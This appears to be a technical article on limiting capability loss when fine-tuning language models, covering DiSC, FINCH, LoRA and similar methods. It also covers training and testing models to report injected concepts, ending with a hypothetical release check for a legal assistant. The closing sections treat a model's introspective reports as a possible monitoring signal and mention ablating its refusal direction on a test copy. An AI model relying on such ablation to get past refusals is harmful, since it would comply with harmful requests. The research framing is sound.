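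The replayed examples may need to be close to the skill at risk. Sheikh replayed the same solutions that had taught a fragile skill, and this nearly eliminated its extra loss. Thede and colleagues included general examples in their legal data, and leaving these out had mixed effects across capabilities. For introspection, close examples would be injection trials.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

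A KL penalty adds the model's divergence from the original to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = loss on the new data + β × KL divergence from the original model

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original but makes it harder to train. The original also has to run alongside the model being trained, which takes memory and time.

LoRA limits the change by training only small added matrices. Merging works after training, by moving the weights part of the way back:

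merged weights = original weights + λ × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original.

Training on text the model writes itself, called on-policy data, should also require smaller changes to the model, because it already assigns that text a high probability. Reinforcement learning uses such data but needs a way to score each answer, which news articles and court rulings don't provide. Padmanabhan and colleagues instead had each model reword the training documents and then trained it on its own versions.

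They compared these methods, including their own, DiSC, on the invented news passages. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5 7B's scores, in percentage points, and its accuracy on questions about the news after training. Its accuracy before training was 15.5%.

| Training | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | −14.9 | −25.4 | −9.2 | 40.9% |
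| On reworded documents | −16.8 | −21.6 | −7.3 | 42.9% |
| With a KL penalty | −10.9 | −22.3 | −3.7 | 40.1% |
| With LoRA | −4.8 | −6.3 | 0.0 | 35.6% |
| Standard, learning rate chosen to limit losses | −4.0 | −4.6 | +3.1 | 36.3% |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit losses | −3.0 | −5.5 | −2.4 | 44.2% |

The first four methods used the learning rate at which the model learned the most news under standard fine-tuning, so a lower rate might have improved the results for LoRA and the KL penalty too.

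The KL penalty helped unevenly. It kept all three losses under 3 points in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, but the model then answered 37% of the news questions correctly instead of 45%. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following fell by 20 points with the penalty and 17 without it. The text used to calculate the penalty may matter. A penalty calculated on news passages limits changes in how the model continues news, but it doesn't directly protect the model's ability to write Python. The publisher could calculate it on programming requests or injection trials instead.

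Rewording the documents didn't reliably help, and it made Qwen3-8B much worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 85% to 50% after training on the reworded documents, but only to 76% after training on the originals. This is surprising, because rewording safety examples had preserved much of a model's reasoning. The safety examples were answers to requests, so rewording them may have preserved the model's own way of answering. Training on a reworded news article gives the model no practice as an assistant.

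LoRA caused smaller losses, but the models also learned less about the news in most cases. Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off for both LoRA and merging, in three models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Giving the fine-tuned weights more influence in the merged model improved legal performance but increased forgetting. They conclude that neither method can separate learning from forgetting, because both restrict useful and harmful changes alike.

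Averaging the weights can do more damage than standard fine-tuning. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B about invented authors, its average score on four general tests fell by 9.6 points after standard fine-tuning and by 15.7 points with a form of weight averaging. They chose each method's settings for its performance on the new task, which may have favoured settings that did little to protect general capabilities.

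### Learning from documents by context distillation

DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts) teaches a model to predict a sentence as if it had just read the part of the document that comes before it. The training has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the assistant. One, the teacher, stays frozen, and the other, the student, learns.
2. Choose five sentences from a document, always including the last.
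3. Show the teacher each chosen sentence with everything that came before it, and show the student the sentence alone.
4. Adjust the student so that its word probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The objective is the average, over the chosen sentences, of

KL(*p*(sentence | earlier text) ‖ *q*(sentence))

where *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* is the student's.

Suppose a court ruling contains the sentence "The notice period is now 30 days". The teacher, which has read the ruling up to that point, gives "30" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 20%. If all the other words count as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, so training moves the student towards the teacher. If the earlier text makes no difference at the word "is", the two copies give the same probabilities, the loss is zero, and that word doesn't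 change the student. Standard fine-tuning would still push the probability of "is" towards 100%, whereas DiSC concentrates on what the document adds.

The method needs only one pass through each copy per document and doesn't generate any text, so it uses less compute than an earlier version of context distillation, in which the teacher had to write continuations for the student to learn from.

Padmanabhan and colleagues report that DiSC kept Qwen2.5 7B's losses in instruction following and mathematics below 5 points, although their table gives 5.5 for mathematics. Llama lost 6.1 points in instruction following. The losses are small partly because the researchers tried ten learning rates and picked the version that had learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points each in instruction following, mathematics and coding.

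The same rule also kept the losses from standard fine-tuning below 5 points in all four models, so DiSC's main advantage is that models learn more for a similar loss. Under this rule, Qwen2.5 7B scored 44% on the news questions with DiSC and 36% with standard fine-tuning, while Llama scored 45% and 34%. DiSC was also less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate. At the highest rate in a direct comparison, Qwen2.5 7B lost 8.4 points in instruction following with DiSC and 14.9 with standard fine-tuning.

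The publisher could use the same rule to choose a learning rate, but the rule limits losses only in the skills it covers. A version that met the limits for coding and mathematics might still have lost introspective ability.

### Slowing down when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, FINCH, comes from a limit on how much a single training step can raise the loss on earlier tasks:

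increase in old loss ≤ *C*₁η√*L* + *C*₂η²*L*

Here η is the learning rate, *L* is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that depend on the network. When η is small, the first term matters most, so FINCH keeps η√*L* roughly constant:

η = base rate / √(recent average loss)

Compared with its value at an average loss of 1, the learning rate is half as high at a loss of 4 and twice as high at a loss of 0.25, unless it reaches a fixed maximum. Training therefore takes small steps at the start, when the new material is most surprising to the model, and larger ones later.

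Some methods reduce forgetting by ignoring surprising tokens or giving them less weight. This works badly when those tokens are what the developer wants to teach, such as the names of new cases. One method that skips uncertain tokens preserved Qwen3-4B's general abilities, but accuracy on the invented authors rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%. FINCH, which uses every token, reached 83.3%, almost the same as standard fine-tuning, while a constant low learning rate reached only 65.8%.

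Across two models and three kinds of training data, average general scores fell by a total of 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a loss about 93% smaller. In these totals, gains on some tests offset losses on others. For example, Llama 3 8B's average fell by 1.2 points after it learned about the authors, but its score on one test of common sense fell by 4.2 and its score on another rose by 2.2. None of the four general tests requires a model to write a program.

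FINCH also protected Qwen3-4B's ability to tell invented answers from correct ones. Accuracy on a test of this ability rose by 3.3 points with FINCH and fell by 9.8 points with standard fine-tuning. But the model's stated confidence still became a worse guide to its accuracy, even though its general scores held steady. How well stated confidence matches accuracy is the only measure of self-knowledge in the studies comparing these methods.

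A lower learning rate might also preserve an introspective signal without preserving the model's reports of it. In experiments with invented grammars by Luo, Lee and colleagues, lowering the learning rate delayed the decay of internal representations much more than it delayed suppression.

### Consulting the original model

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) describes a method that involves no further training. The fine-tuned model first answers a question. The original model then writes the final reply, using the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

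The researchers tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the method recovered:

recovery = (combined score − lower score) / (higher score − lower score)

On a set of recent programming problems, the original models averaged 20.1%, the coding models 55.5% and the combination 53.4%, so the combination kept about 94% of the gain. On instruction following, the three scores were 75.0%, 45.1% and 74.8%. Across all the tests, the combination kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses.

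Rereading alone doesn't explain the results. When the original nutrition models reread their own answers, their estimates for English meals didn't improve, and the fine-tuned models still treated non-food queries as food after rereading theirs. But the method takes more computation, because every question needs two models and two answers. It can also fail to follow part of an instruction. One original model with 7 billion weights often returned only a boxed mathematical answer and left out required words or sections.

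The original model keeps its capacity for introspection because its weights don't change, but it can report only on its own processing. If the publisher wants to know whether the fine-tuned model noticed something unusual while writing the first answer, the original can't help, because it has access to that model's text but not its activations.

### Protecting introspective reports

Preference pairs are the most promising replacement for supervised examples, since OLMo learned to report injections when trained on them but not when trained to imitate the preferred answers alone. The publisher could use DiSC to teach new law and then preference pairs to teach its editors' style. Thede and colleagues found that a final stage of preference training reversed some other losses. It is still unknown whether preference training would protect introspection in a model that already had it.

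The publisher can also remove training examples in which an assistant denies having internal states, because such answers can become automatic. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025), when DeepSeek-7B was asked about injected thoughts, it typically said that it was an AI language model and couldn't detect or interpret thoughts. It reported only 3 of 240 injections.

Developers have a reason to discourage claims about inner states. A model trained on human writing can fluently describe thoughts and feelings whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them, and users may believe it. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, for example, often reported injections that hadn't happened. Training that removes every denial and adds confident claims could therefore replace one inaccurate habit with another.

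A balanced training target would make the model's answer depend on the evidence. When asked about an injected thought, the model should say whether it detects one, without mentioning feelings. When asked whether it is conscious, it could say that nobody knows, but it shouldn't add that it has no internal states, because its activations are internal states. The wording of such examples matters, since tentatively worded preference pairs didn't improve detection.

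Written examples alone can't teach all of this. The right answer to a question about an injection depends on the model's activations at that moment, so the training has to include real injections.

### Training a model to detect injections

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) turned sentence localization into a training task. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained Llama models to give that sentence's number. They varied the concept, strength and layer of the injection, and used LoRA with at most about 3,000 examples.

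They then tested the models on 50 concepts that weren't in the training data, at many combinations of layer and strength. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 10% being chance:

| Model | Before | After training on concept vectors | After training on random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 16.8 |

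The results behind these averages varied widely with the injection layer and strength. The two larger models already reached 100% at their best settings before training, so training mainly widened the range of settings at which they succeeded. The smallest model's best result rose from 15.4% to 100%. Always injecting at the same layer during training worked less well, giving the smallest model an average of 28.2%.

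Hahami and colleagues describe the effect on standard benchmarks as negligible. In the version of Llama 1B that reached 60.6%, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, while the score on a test of common sense stayed level. The 8B model's MMLU score fell by 1.9 points. If they used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the 1B model's fall of 2.4 points is too large to be chance. They didn't report tests of coding, so a developer who used this training to repair introspection would need to check that it hadn't damaged other capabilities.

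Fonseca Rivera trained DeepSeek-7B on open questions, in which the model had to say whether there was an injection and name the concept. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information into its reply. Half of the training examples had no injection and taught the model to say that it detected nothing. Fonseca Rivera trained the model with 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others. At the weakest injection strength, it reported 95% of the injections and correctly named 85% of the concepts. At the strongest, it still reported 95% of the injections but correctly named only 55% of the concepts, often because it began to repeat itself.

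Both studies used LoRA, so the new ability is in a small adapter that a developer can attach or remove. The publisher could attach an introspection adapter only when it wanted a report, which would leave the assistant's ordinary answers unchanged. But the adapter changes the processing that the model is reporting on. An adapter trained on the general assistant also might not work on the legal version, so the publisher would have to test it again after each round of fine-tuning.

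Hahami and colleagues distinguish introspection fine-tuning from activation oracles, which are models that Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain activations. An oracle interprets a recorded state afterwards, like an outside observer, whereas introspection fine-tuning trains a model to report on a disturbance while processing the text.

### Learned answers or observation

A model trained to report injections may have learned which answers give a low loss, without observing anything about itself. At worst, it could have memorised that one vector goes with "volcano" and another with "castle", or learned to answer "yes" whenever the question mentions a thought. Researchers can rule out the simpler explanations of this kind with three controls.

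Fonseca Rivera's model did well on "volcano", "glacier" and "octopus", none of which was in its training data, so memorised pairs can't explain its performance on them. The test included only 20 new concepts, though, so the 85% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%.

False positives show whether the model has just learned to say "yes". In 60 trials without an injection, the trained model never falsely reported one, compared with 4 false reports before training. This rules out indiscriminate claims, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. Gaslight prompts like those of Singh and colleagues would be a harder test.

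Testing a model on a task it wasn't trained on shows whether it has learned something more general than how to complete one kind of prompt. Hahami and colleagues asked their models which of two sentences contained the stronger injection. In a version of Llama 1B that was also trained to name the injected concept, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they interpret as transfer to a new task. But guessing would give 50%, so on average the trained model did about as well as chance. At the best layer and injection strength, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer, but only for some layers and strengths.

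Passing all three controls would show that a model's reports depend on its internal state and generalise, but not that the model represents its own processing as such. Fonseca Rivera acknowledges that the trained model may be matching patterns in its activations without any self-awareness. A reliable pattern-matcher could still be useful to a publisher that wants a warning when something unusual happens inside its assistant.

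Repair training might teach the model a new way to detect injections instead of restoring the old one. As with coding, the publisher could check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the ability. The publisher should also keep at least one introspection test out of the repair training, or it will have no independent way to check the result.

### A release check for the legal assistant

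Suppose the publisher has finished the model's legal training and must decide whether to release the new assistant. The model is open, so the publisher can inject concepts into it. The publisher also ran every test on the original model before training began.

CapTrack's severity bands are a starting point for the limits. Thede and colleagues call a relative fall of 1% to 5% minor, 5% to 10% moderate, 10% to 20% major, and anything larger catastrophic. The publisher accepts minor losses in coding and reasoning, so a coding score of 80% may fall to 76%. To measure a change this small, it uses 2,000 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

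For introspection, it sets separate limits on the model's reports and on the evidence behind them, which it measures with the AUC and the choice between two sentences.

| Test | Original | Limit | After legal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions answered correctly | 62% | at least 70% | 74% |
| Programs that pass their tests | 80% | at least 76% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 85% | at least 81% | 84% |
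| Harmful requests refused | 97% | at least 95% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered | 96% | at least 93% | 95% |
| Brier score for stated confidence | 0.15 | at most 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Injections reported | 40% | at least 30% | **12%** |
| False positives in 1,000 trials | 5 | at most 10 | 0 |
| AUC for injections | 0.95 | at least 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Altered sentence chosen from two | 76% | at least 70% | 75% |

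The assistant passes every test, including coding and reasoning, except one. It reports fewer than a third as many injections as before. The publisher first recalculates the concept vectors and searches again for the best layer and strength, in case the old settings no longer suit the new model. If the detection rate is still low, the other introspection results suggest that the model still has the information but now has a higher threshold for reporting it. The AUC and the results for choosing between sentences have barely changed, and the false positives have disappeared.

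The publisher should then search the training data for denials of internal states and for refusals of unclear or unusual questions. It can remove these, retrain from the original assistant, and repeat every test in the table. To confirm the diagnosis, it could remove the refusal direction from a test copy and see whether the introspective reports return. It shouldn't release that copy, because the copy might also comply with harmful requests, such as a request to forge a will.

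The repair would depend on the results. If false positives had risen instead, the assistant would be behaving more like a base model, and a final round of preference training would be worth trying. If both the AUC and accuracy at choosing between sentences had fallen, the underlying signal would be weaker, and the publisher could return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain with DiSC or a lower learning rate. Introspection fine-tuning would be the last option, because it can produce good reports without recovering whatever the legal training damaged.

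If none of this works, whether to release the new version depends on how the publisher uses the assistant's reports about itself. An assistant that only answers questions about leases may still be fit for release, as long as nobody treats its "no" as evidence that nothing unusual is happening inside it. If the publisher relies on those reports to monitor the assistant, it should keep the old version in service until the new one passes.
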